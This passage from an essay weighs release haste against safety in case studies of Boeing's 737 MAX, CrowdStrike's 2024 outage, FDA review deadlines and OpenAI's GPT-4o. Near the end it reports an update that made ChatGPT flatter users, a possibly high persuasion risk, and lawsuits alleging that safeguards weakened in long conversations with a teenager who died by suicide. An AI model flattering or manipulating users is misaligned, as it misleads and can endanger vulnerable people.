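Updating the 737 is easier to defend than releasing it with this version of MCAS. When Boeing repaired the aircraft, it kept the new engines and the old airframe, but made MCAS use both sensors and act only once, and recommended simulator training. Boeing could have avoided the fault and still saved most of the time it gained by updating the 737.

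The FAA also had a chance to ground the aircraft between the crashes. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, arguing that it lacked the data to justify a grounding. A grounding from mid-December would have prevented the second crash, but it would have been expensive for airlines. Southwest reportedly lost $67,000 a day on each of its 34 MAX aircraft once they were grounded. At that rate, the earlier grounding would have cost it about $200 million by the date of the second crash.

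### The production cap after January 2024

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The new aircraft had left the factory without four key bolts, according to Reuters' *Boeing wins FAA approval to hike 737 MAX production to 42 planes* (2025). The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, blamed inadequate training and oversight at Boeing, according to Flying's *Boeing Allowed to Increase 737 Max Production*. Because this was a manufacturing defect, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month. It had never imposed this kind of cap before.

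For more than a year, the cap had little direct effect on output. Investigations and a strike of almost eight weeks kept production well below 38 a month in 2024, and Boeing reached the cap only in the second quarter of 2025, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. In October 2025 the FAA raised the cap to 42 after inspecting the production lines, as Yamat and Funk (2025) reported. If Boeing could otherwise have built 42 a month as soon as it reached 38, the cap held back at most about 25 aircraft. At Moody's older estimate, those aircraft represent $300 million to $375 million in profit. Boeing has a long backlog, so most of this profit was probably postponed rather than lost.

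In May 2026 Boeing completed the FAA's review for building the 737 MAX at 47 a month, but by then its own capacity was a tighter limit than the FAA's. Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* attributes the slow progress toward a steady 47 to a shortage of wings. Boeing now hopes to reach 52 a month in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*. Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, told AviationPros that Renton could not build 57 a month "with our current safety and quality processes." Boeing has therefore added a production line in Everett, Washington, spending more money so that it can build faster without reducing its checks.

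There is much less public evidence about defects. In September 2025, after a review of production quality, the FAA (2025) let Boeing resume issuing some of the certificates that declare individual aircraft safe to fly, with Boeing and the agency alternating weeks. That decision and the higher limits show that inspectors were satisfied, but the FAA has justified them by its reviews, not by published counts of defects per aircraft, so outsiders cannot measure the improvement. Boeing also replaced its senior leadership after the door-plug accident, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*, and changed its manufacturing processes. Even if defects clearly fell, outsiders could not tell how much of the fall came from building more slowly.

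## CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

On July 19, 2024, the US cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers at once, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. CrowdStrike could probably have prevented most of the harm by sending the update to a few computers first and waiting an hour, whereas Boeing would have needed months to repair MCAS before it released the 737 MAX. But CrowdStrike had a reason to hurry, because attackers can take advantage of any delay in a security update.

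### Why threat updates went to everyone

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, installs a program called a sensor on each of a customer's computers. The sensor monitors other programs and blocks behavior that looks like an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where it can observe activity across the whole system. Windows loads this part early in start-up so that malicious software cannot start first.

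CrowdStrike updates Falcon in two ways. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company releases new versions of the sensor's code first to its own machines, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. These precautions did not apply to threat updates, which are files describing patterns of behavior for the sensor to look for. CrowdStrike regarded these files as configuration data, not code, and sent them out quickly so that sensors could watch for a new kind of attack without waiting for new code.

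There is a good argument for sending threat updates to all customers quickly. If every update took three weeks to reach them all, attackers would have three weeks to use a method that CrowdStrike already knew how to recognize. The updates were also small and frequent, like the releases that DORA recommends. But even a small change can do great harm if every customer receives it at once.

### How the update crashed Windows

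In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a version of the sensor that could look for attacks through named pipes, a Windows mechanism that programs use to exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mistake in that version:

1. The definition of the new type of rule had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.
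2. In the automated tests and the first rules that customers received, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which accepts any value. The sensor therefore never tried to read the missing value.
3. On July 19 CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field.
4. A program called the Content Validator checked the new rules before release. It assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values, so it approved them.
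5. On customers' computers, the sensor looked for the 21st value and read past the end of its list into invalid memory. It had no check to stop it from doing this. Because the error occurred in the kernel, all of Windows crashed.

The mistake had been in customers' sensors for nearly five months. CrowdStrike had run a stress test in March and released four sets of rules without trouble, which made its engineers more confident in the fifth. But those successes were weak evidence, because none of the earlier rules used the 21st field. Microsoft's certification tests could not catch the problem either, because they cover each new sensor version with the threat files available at that time, and CrowdStrike wrote this file months later.

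Another five months of the same tests would have found nothing. But if CrowdStrike had loaded the new file onto a single Windows computer with an up-to-date sensor, that computer would almost certainly have crashed. The company skipped this test because it trusted the validator and the earlier releases. The test would have taken little time, as would the safety analysis that Boeing failed to repeat after making MCAS more powerful.

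Shareholders who sued CrowdStrike cited former employees as saying that it had "no test plans and no quality assurance team," and alleged that executives put "speed over everything else," according to Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026). The claim about testing is hard to reconcile with the tests that CrowdStrike describes, though the company was already facing lawsuits when it gave that account. Threat updates had fewer safeguards than new versions of the sensor, which is better evidence that CrowdStrike put speed first, at least for these updates.

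### Why a rollback did not repair the damage

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it with a good version at 05:27, 78 minutes later. This protected computers that connected later, but many of those that had already crashed could not download the replacement because, each time they restarted, the sensor loaded early, read the bad file from the disk and crashed Windows again.

Some computers downloaded the good file before crashing, and CrowdStrike advised customers to restart them on a wired network to make this more likely. On the others, someone had to start Windows in safe mode, which loads only its essential parts, and delete the faulty file. If the disk was encrypted, this could also require a recovery key. Delta Air Lines reset 40,000 servers by hand, according to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*.

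CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on July 22. It reported that more than 97% of Windows sensors were online by the evening of July 24 and about 99% by July 29. But these figures include sensors on computers that never crashed, so they make the recovery look faster than it was. If half of all sensors had gone down, 97% online would mean that 94% of the crashed computers were working again. The 99% figure is close to normal, since the number of connected sensors usually varies by about 1% from week to week.

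CrowdStrike's replacement file cost no more to send out than any other patch, but its customers had to pay technicians to repair computers one at a time. A rollback works well only if the faulty product has not damaged whatever is needed to replace it. It also cannot reverse effects of the failure such as canceled flights.

CrowdStrike could not have limited the damage much by reacting a little faster. On average, about 109,000 computers crashed in each of the 78 minutes before it withdrew the file. At that rate, more than a million would still have crashed if an engineer had withdrawn it within ten minutes.

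### What the outage cost

Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers. GeekWire reported that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, and that Microsoft attributed the wide disruption to the use of CrowdStrike by companies that run critical services. Those affected included airlines, banks, hospitals and 911 emergency lines.

ITPro puts the cost to affected companies at $5.4 billion but does not name who made the estimate. That is about $635 per crashed computer, a plausible average, but losses varied widely. Delta estimates that it lost more than $500 million. It canceled about 7,000 flights in five days, while United Airlines canceled about 1,500, according to AJC's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). CrowdStrike and Microsoft have blamed Delta's slow recovery on outdated systems and its refusal of help, CRN's *5 Things To Watch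 In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports. The harm from a bad release therefore depends partly on how well its users have prepared for one.

CrowdStrike itself has paid for only a small part of the losses. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its annual report, lists $60.1 million of outage-related expenses in the fiscal year to January 2025 and $117.7 million in the next, after expected insurance payments. The total is about 3% of the $5.4 billion, excluding the concessions the company offered customers to keep their business.

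CrowdStrike's shareholders had a stronger reason to want caution. Reuters reported that the share price fell 32% in the 11 days after the outage, cutting the company's market value by $25 billion, almost five times the estimated loss to affected companies. The fear of losing customers can therefore make a firm careful even when it pays for little of the damage directly. But this happens only if the firm takes the risk seriously beforehand, and CrowdStrike's engineers believed that the file was safe.

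### One percent first, then an hour's wait

If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the same computers and waited an hour before sending it to the rest, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, and Delta would have had about 400 servers to reset. At the same average cost per computer, the loss would have been $54 million instead of $5.4 billion. It would probably have been smaller still, because an airline that loses one computer in a hundred can usually keep flying.

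CrowdStrike would have had to monitor the first group separately. A loss of 1% of sensors might have looked like normal weekly variation in the total, but nearly every computer in the first group would soon have stopped responding.

Waiting also has a cost, since most customers go without the new protection for an hour. Let p be the chance that an update is as harmful as the one in July, and L the loss if it reaches everyone. Let d be the hourly cost of leaving everyone without the new protection, and t the wait in hours. If a fraction f of computers receives the update first, and the company always notices a serious fault in that group, then

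expected saving = p(1 − f)L,

cost of waiting = (1 − f)dt.

The saving and the cost both apply to the computers that wait, so 1 − f cancels out. A staged release is worthwhile when

pL > dt.

If one update in 10,000 would cause a $5.4 billion loss, the expected loss per update (pL) is $540,000. Waiting an hour is then worthwhile unless the delay costs customers more than that in additional successful attacks, or about six cents per computer. The one-in-10,000 frequency is an assumption, but if bad updates were ten times rarer, the limit would still be $54,000.

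Delaying the July update by an hour would probably have done little harm. The update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and customers would have kept all their existing protection in the meantime. CrowdStrike had already gone 86 days without releasing rules of this type.

The justified wait can be much shorter during an attack. Suppose criminals are breaking into one unprotected computer in 10,000 every hour, at a cost of $10,000 each, and a new rule would stop them. Across 8.5 million computers, the loss would be $8.5 million an hour, and the longest worthwhile wait would be less than four minutes. CrowdStrike could still load the file onto its own test machines before release, but a fixed one-hour delay would do more harm than good. A security company therefore needs different waits for different updates. The same conflict arises on a larger scale when an AI company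 decides whether to give defenders a powerful model before everyone else.

Even a long wait may not expose every fault. The July 2024 fault was easy to detect because computers crashed soon after receiving the file. If an update made the sensor miss a rare kind of attack, the first group of computers to receive it would appear to work normally after an hour and perhaps after a month.

### What CrowdStrike changed

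After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing threat updates in stages, pausing at each stage to collect data on how the computers are running. Customers give up more protection the longer these pauses last, but the root-cause analysis does not give their length.

CrowdStrike also made the following changes:

- Its tools now check that the sensor supplies as many values as a rule's definition requires.
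- The sensor checks the length of its list before reading from it, so the same mismatch should no longer crash Windows.
- Tests put specific values, as well as wildcards, in every field.
- Engineers test every new rule before release, not only the first of its type.
- Customers can choose when and where to install threat updates.

These checks took little work compared with the damage the outage caused. CrowdStrike wrote the first on July 19, the day of the outage, and was using it eight days later. It added the second on July 25, but the fix wasn't ready for all affected versions of the sensor until August. It also hired two outside firms to review the code.

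When customers can choose when to install threat updates, a hospital that waits a day is safer from a faulty file but more exposed to a new attack. It also relies on other customers to go first, and if everyone waited, nobody would discover the faults. CrowdStrike still has to decide which computers get updates first, preferably ones whose failure would do little harm.

Cloudflare, which manages web traffic, made a similar mistake in November 2025 and suffered its worst outage in six years. A seemingly minor change had made a configuration file larger than expected, and the file spread across the company's network and caused crashes, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*. A configuration file is no safer than code if a program can crash while reading it.

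### The lawsuits in 2026

The shareholders' case is over. In January 2026 Robert Pitman, a federal judge in Texas, ruled that they had not plausibly alleged an intent to defraud, and they did not appeal. The ruling concerned what CrowdStrike had told investors, not whether it had tested the update carefully enough.

Airline passengers have also lost so far. Pitman dismissed their case in June 2025 because the federal Airline Deregulation Act barred their claims. He also reasoned that software vendors would probably charge airlines more if they were liable for disrupted flights, as Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* reports. Higher charges might be reasonable in exchange for more careful releases, since outages also hurt passengers, who have no say in which security software an airline buys. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld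 the dismissal in May. Curley's *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit* (2026) reports that by September a passenger had asked the Supreme Court to hear the case.

The outage also led to an insurance dispute. United is suing Homesite Insurance for a $5 million share of its losses and says its other insurers have paid their shares, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports Homesite's reply that third parties had already compensated United in full.

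Delta's lawsuit bears most directly on the decision to release the update to everyone. The airline alleges that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, partly because it sent the file "without staged deployments." In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue that claim, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). CrowdStrike has sued Delta in turn, and both cases were pending in June 2026.

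## Drug approval, where both haste and delay have been measured

Nobody knows how many attacks would succeed if CrowdStrike held every threat update for an hour, so the harm from that delay can only be guessed. There is better evidence on drug approval. In the United States, the date of the FDA's decision on each new drug is recorded, doctors prescribe the drug for years afterwards, and sales figures and reports of side effects accumulate. Researchers can use these records to estimate what patients lose when a bad drug is approved too early or a good one too late. The estimates are still so uncertain that a different count for one painkiller can turn a large gain into a loss.

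### From thalidomide to review deadlines

Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, caused severe limb defects in thousands of children whose mothers took it during pregnancy. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the American application for the FDA, kept asking for more data. She was still waiting in November 1961, when doctors in Germany connected the drug with the defects. Her delay did Americans little harm, since they had other sedatives, and it protected them because people elsewhere had taken the drug first.

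Congress responded in 1962 with a law that required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. It also ended a rule that let a company start selling a drug if the FDA had not objected within a fixed time. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the law had done consumers more harm than good. The number of new drugs had fallen by more than half, and he found little sign that the law had kept many useless ones off the market. His comparison is open to doubt, because the number was already falling before 1962 and companies may have been running out of easy discoveries.

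Critics used the phrase "drug lag" for the extra time Americans waited for drugs already available abroad. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) reports that from the 1970s to the 1990s, these critics complained that the FDA took too long to approve drugs, not that it rejected too many.

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies paid fees to the FDA, which agreed in return to decide on nine in ten applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for priority drugs, which improve significantly on existing treatments or have no satisfactory alternative, and 12 months for standard ones. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error* (2008) reports that Congress shortened the standard deadline to 10 months in 1997, and that opponents thought the fees made the FDA too dependent on the companies it regulated.

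Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Part of the drop came from more money. The FDA's drug center grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and by 2008 fees covered about half the cost of reviewing new drugs. Hiring more reviewers shortens the queue without making any review less careful. A deadline is riskier because reviewers can meet it by skipping part of the review.

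### Approvals just before the deadline

The deadlines clearly affected the timing of drug approvals. Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 drugs with new active ingredients, approved between 1950 and 2008, and estimated the approval rate in each month among drugs still under review. For priority drugs, which had a six-month deadline, the rate was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. For standard drugs, the rate peaked in the twelfth month, and the peak moved to the tenth when Congress moved the deadline. There was no such peak before the 1992 law.

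Daniel Carpenter, who also helped develop the model of regulatory errors, had already examined whether the last-minute approvals were worse. He published the first results with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in March 2008. The FDA found mistakes in their data. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings, replied that the agency's records were missing others, and issued a revised count.

KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. A severe problem meant that the drug left the market or received a black-box warning, the strongest warning a drug label can carry. The original figures were 14% and 3%, a wider gap.

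These percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 18 percentage points. The 2012 study is also imprecise. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. But the standard errors imply that the true ratio for withdrawals could be from about 1.5 to 32, so both studies support the direction of the effect much better than its size.

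A more basic objection is that the FDA did not choose at random which drugs to approve just before the deadline. Reviewers may finish easy cases early and spend all the available time on drugs that already worry them. Carpenter and colleagues controlled for each drug's disease, novelty, priority status and maker's experience, and also compared closely matched drugs. A further comparison with drugs approved at the same stage of review before deadlines existed supported the result. The result could still reflect doubts that reviewers had about a drug but the data do not record.

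Reviewers facing a deadline didn't have to approve a drug, since they could send the application back to the company. Deadlines more likely harmed the final steps of a review. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of rushing to finish drug labels, which tell doctors who should not take a drug and what to watch for. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before a committee of outside advisers.

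If haste caused the whole difference in the corrected figures, it led to about nine additional drugs with severe safety problems in 13 years. The harm from last-minute approval has to be weighed against months of earlier access to hundreds of drugs. Carpenter and his co-authors accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm.

### Life-years gained and lost

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, tried to calculate that balance from drug sales, review times and withdrawals. They estimated that the user-fee law was worth $14 billion to $31 billion to patients and drug companies together, the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that unsafe drugs took at most about 56,000 years of life. They called this an extreme upper bound because it attributes every safety withdrawal since 1992 to the law and assumes that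 the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

On these figures, the gain is 2.5 to 5.5 times the largest possible loss. However, the life-years gained are converted from a dollar estimate. Dividing $14 billion and $31 billion by $100,000 per year of life gives exactly the published range. That dollar total includes $7 billion to $11 billion that went to drug companies. The patients' share is worth 70,000 to 200,000 life-years, which still exceeds the loss.

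The dollar value assigned to a year of life matters more. Philipson and Sun put the safety cost at $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion, which implies a value of $100,000 to $300,000 for each year lost. At $300,000 per year, the law's total benefit would equal only about 47,000 to 103,000 life-years, and the low end of that range is below the upper bound on the harm.

The estimate of harm is also weaker than the phrase "extreme upper bound" suggests, because it relies on reports that doctors, patients and companies send to the FDA, and most side effects are never reported. Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller, shows how large the gap can be. The FDA approved it in 1999 after a priority review of about six months, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Estimates based on the reports came to about 1,350 deaths. But David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues compared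 patients on Vioxx with those on similar painkillers in a large California health plan. In 2005 they estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks across the country.

If 44% of those were fatal and each death took away about 16 years of life, Vioxx alone caused the loss of at least 630,000 life-years, twice the highest estimate of the law's total gain. Sandra Kweder, another FDA official, objected that these were not real deaths but the output of a mathematical model built on assumptions. Even a quarter of 630,000 life-years would be nearly three times the supposed upper bound for all withdrawn drugs.

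The law is to blame for these deaths only if Vioxx would otherwise have stayed off the market. Assuming a loss of 630,000 life-years, the law would have to have made the approval of Vioxx 22 to 49 percentage points more likely to cancel out its estimated benefit. That seems like a large effect, since a slower review would have examined the same trials. The clearest proof of harm came years later, from a trial in which the danger appeared after patients had taken the drug for about 18 months. To catch it before approval, the FDA would have needed a longer trial, not more time to review the existing ones.

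Faster review therefore probably did more good than harm for most drugs, but whether it did so overall depends on one or two disasters whose harm nobody has measured well.

### How much proof a drug should need

The FDA generally approves a drug only if a useless one would have had at most a 2.5% chance of doing so well in its trial. It uses the same limit for mild and deadly diseases. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates what the limit would be if the agency weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the limit would rise to between 23.9% and 27.8%. It would fall to between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer, which does much less harm to the average patient.

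Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the method in an earlier version of the paper. They measure harm on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). The harm to each patient from a useless drug's side effects, c1, is 0.07. The harm from going without a drug that works, c2, is the severity of the disease, which they estimate from national figures on deaths and disability. It is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer.

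Suppose that N people have the disease, and that the trial gives the drug to n patients and a placebo or the existing treatment to n others. Let α be the chance of approving a useless drug and β the chance of rejecting a useful one. If half of all candidate drugs work, the expected harm is half of

N·c1·α + N·c2·β + n·c1 + γ·n·N·c2.

The first two terms are the harm from a wrong decision. The third is the harm to trial patients who take a useless drug, and the last is the harm from delay, because everyone with the disease waits while the trial recruits. Montazerhodjat and Lo set γ at 0.00004, so a trial with 1,000 patients in each group counts as 4% as harmful as rejecting a good drug outright.

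The FDA approves the drug if its measured benefit, divided by the standard error, is above some bar λ. A useless drug scores 0 on average and a useful one scores d, which grows with the size of the trial. Raising the bar slightly blocks a few more useless drugs and a few more useful ones. The best bar is the point at which these two effects cancel out:

λ = d/2 + ln(c1/c2)/d.

In the pancreatic cancer trial, d is 2.83, so λ = 1.42 − 0.82 = 0.60, and a useless drug has about a 27% chance of scoring at least that high. In the prostate cancer trial, d is 4.34, so λ = 2.17 + 0.08 = 2.25, and the chance is 1.2%. The usual 2.5% standard sets the bar at 1.96 for every disease. The table gives the 2015 version's results for five diseases, which use unrounded severities.

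| Disease | Severity (c2) | Patients in each group | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

A severe disease thus justifies both a lower standard of evidence and a shorter trial. Trial size matters because even if the two errors did equal harm, the optimal chance of approving a useless drug would be about 8% in the smaller pancreatic trial and 1.5% in the larger prostate one. The standard for a prostate cancer drug is strict mainly because millions of men have the disease and many of them can wait, which justifies a large trial.

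The weakest assumption is that half of all candidates work. If only one in ten did, the odds against a drug would multiply c1/c2 by nine. For a pancreatic trial of the same size, the best chance of approving an ineffective drug would then fall from about 28% to about 8.5%. If an agency kept the 28% standard, about 72% of the drugs it approved would be ineffective. The FDA's draft guidance on using such prior probabilities in trials describes them as information from before the study rather than personal belief, and *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) calls this a good way to frame them.

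The model also leaves out the money that patients and insurers spend on useless drugs, and the weaker incentive to run good trials when a poor one is enough for approval. Both are reasons for a stricter standard than the table gives, but not for using the same standard for pancreatic cancer and diabetes drugs.

### The vouchers of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the FDA began offering some companies a much faster review through its commissioner's voucher program. A company can submit parts of its application early, and senior officials meet the reviewers to discuss their recommendations. *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* sets a target of one to two months instead of six or more, with no change in the standards of safety and effectiveness. Drugs can qualify because they meet a medical need, but also because they are affordable or their makers move production to the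 United States.

Under the program, the FDA approved Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill Foundayo in April 2026, 50 days after filing and 294 days before its deadline (Wonder, 2026, *FDA approves first new molecular entity under National Priority Voucher Program*). It was the fastest approval of a drug with a new active ingredient since 2002. The months saved matter a great deal to some patients. One of the early approvals was a drug combination for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, that cut deaths by 54% in its trial, according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*.

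Early submission saves time because reviewers can start reading before the last trial ends, but it is less clear that the rest of the work fits into two months. In The Scientist's *New FDA Policies for Faster Drug Reviews Met with Mixed Reactions*, Aaron Kesselheim, a physician at Harvard Medical School, said that reviewers usually analyze a company's data from scratch and asked what corners the agency would cut. The FDA's drug center had also lost nearly 20% of its staff, according to The Independent's *Takeaways from the AP's report on turmoil*, which added that two senior officials had declined to sign approvals under the program and that vouchers had repeatedly gone to companies that agreed to cut their prices.

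A voucher did not guarantee approval, as when the FDA rejected bitopertin, a drug for the rare disease protoporphyria. According to BioSpace's *FDA's new voucher program hints at broader policy agenda, making many 'uncomfortable'*, Sanofi reportedly asked to give up its voucher for the diabetes drug Tzield after a senior official interfered in the review. The article also quotes Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, who called the program redundant because the agency already had several faster routes to approval.

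By November 2026, 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers had won approval. The FDA had awarded no new vouchers since Marty Makary, the commissioner who created the program, left in May. Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the program, but a spokesperson told BioSpace that work was continuing (*FDA's commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*). The nine products still waiting may return to a standard review of 10 to 12 months, according to *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* in Psychiatric Times.

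The FDA has shown that it can decide in weeks, but it is too early to tell whether those decisions were good. All 12 approvals came within the previous year, and Vioxx was on the market for five years before Merck withdrew it. Even a long wait may not settle the question, because there are so few drugs. If voucher drugs developed severe safety problems at the 15% rate found in the deadline study's worse group, there would still be a 14% chance that none of the 12 would have one. The agency also chose which drugs received vouchers, partly for political reasons, so a good safety record might reflect the choice of drugs rather than the quality of the reviews.

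### What other products can borrow

Any company that has announced a launch date has the same incentive as a drug reviewer near a deadline to finish on time, because people notice a missed date immediately but may not discover a missed fault for years. The company can reduce the risk of releasing a faulty product by finishing its most important checks well before the date, or by moving the date if a late check fails. It can also vary its standard of proof, as drug regulators do. A product that meets an urgent need and has no substitute should require less evidence than a small improvement to an existing one.

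Controlled trials are harder to copy. A drug trial assigns patients at random, the drug stays the same after approval, and researchers decide in advance what to measure. CrowdStrike could choose at random which computers receive an update first, and an AI developer could compare users of a new model with users of the old one. But people find new uses for an AI model after its release, and the developer keeps changing it. Trials of any kind also tend to miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 2,400 people has about a one-in-five chance of including at least one case.

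The calculation for pancreatic cancer also depends on who bears the risk. The patients who might be harmed by a useless drug might also be saved by a good one, and they can refuse treatment. Most drugs do little harm to anyone else, although thalidomide injured children who had no choice. If a product can hurt outsiders, c1 has to include their losses. If outsiders were harmed as much as patients, the acceptable chance of approving a useless pancreatic cancer drug would fall from about 28% to 20% in a trial of the same size. An AI model that helps criminals break into hospitals could harm far more people than use it, and the people harmed would have had no chance to refuse.

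## OpenAI's GPT-4o: short testing and a withdrawn update

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, in May 2024 after safety tests that some of its own staff considered rushed. In April 2025 it released an update to the model that made its chatbot, ChatGPT, flatter users. None of the tests before the update's release measured flattery. Haste explains much of what went wrong at the launch, but much less of the problem with the update.

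### The week of testing in May 2024

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's developer conference. That July, the Washington Post reported in an article carried by the Sun Journal that testers had compressed the checks for catastrophic risks into a single week. One person told the Post, "We basically failed at the process." The checks were the first big test of OpenAI's safety framework, and the company had invited employees to a launch party before they began.

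*Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reported, citing anonymous sources, that the safety teams had nine days for testing and worked more than 20 hours a day. They asked Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed other launches for them, but this time she told them the date could not change because OpenAI wanted to draw attention away from Google. The teams had not finished or verified all their tests by the launch, though their preliminary assessment was that the model was safe.

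OpenAI disputes part of this account and says that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates. A member of its testing team confirmed to the Post that the tests took one week and that the timing was "squeezed," but said a week was enough. The team had rehearsed beforehand and had human evaluators ready in several cities. If the results had been alarming, OpenAI would have launched an earlier version of GPT-4o that it had already tested. This was a sensible precaution because it let the company keep its launch date without releasing a model that had tested badly.

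The testers also did more work than the number of days suggests, because nine 20-hour days contain as many hours as four and a half ordinary working weeks. But tired testers miss things, and overtime does not give reviewers more time to think. OpenAI had to warn the advisers who review its risk scores that they would have little time.

The most serious claim concerns persuasion, a model's ability to change people's views. OpenAI had promised not to release any model with a "high" risk rating, and it rated GPT-4o "medium." According to one of Kahn and colleagues' sources, a safety researcher found after the launch that the model might deserve a "high" rating. OpenAI replied that the later tests used a flawed method and that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely. The reported safe use is weak evidence, because people are unlikely to report that a chatbot has talked them into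 a false belief.

OpenAI told the Post that it would allow more time in future. But in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. These reports concern newer models, but they suggest that the short testing in 2024 was not an exception.

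### What the lawsuits add

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In their *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI, his parents allege that the company compressed months of planned safety tests into one week and that Sam Altman, its chief executive, personally overruled staff who wanted more time. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats both allegations.

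The Raines credit press reports for their claim about the length of testing, so the lawsuits are not independent evidence on that point. Neither the Post nor Kahn and colleagues mentioned months of planned tests, and Kahn and colleagues reported that it was Murati who refused the extra time.

The Raines' complaint also cites test scores that may matter more than the schedule. OpenAI published them in August 2025 with a later model, GPT-5. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly in 100% of single-question tests, but in only 73.5% of conversations with several turns. If each conversation independently has a 26.5% chance of failure, ten conversations have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one failure, while thousands of single questions might expose none.

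The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had updated GPT-4o several times since 2024, and the conversations may have included harder requests. But if OpenAI relied mainly on single questions in 2024, as the Raines infer, a different kind of test would have helped more than extra weeks of the same one. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

OpenAI has said in court that GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing before its launch, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's lawyers also say the model directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times and that he disguised his intentions. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively, but it does not discuss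 how long the tests took.

A California court coordinated twelve cases about ChatGPT in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that by November at least eight states had also sued over harm to children and vulnerable adults. If any of these cases reaches trial, internal records could show how much testing OpenAI had planned and who shortened it.

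### How the April 2025 update came to flatter users

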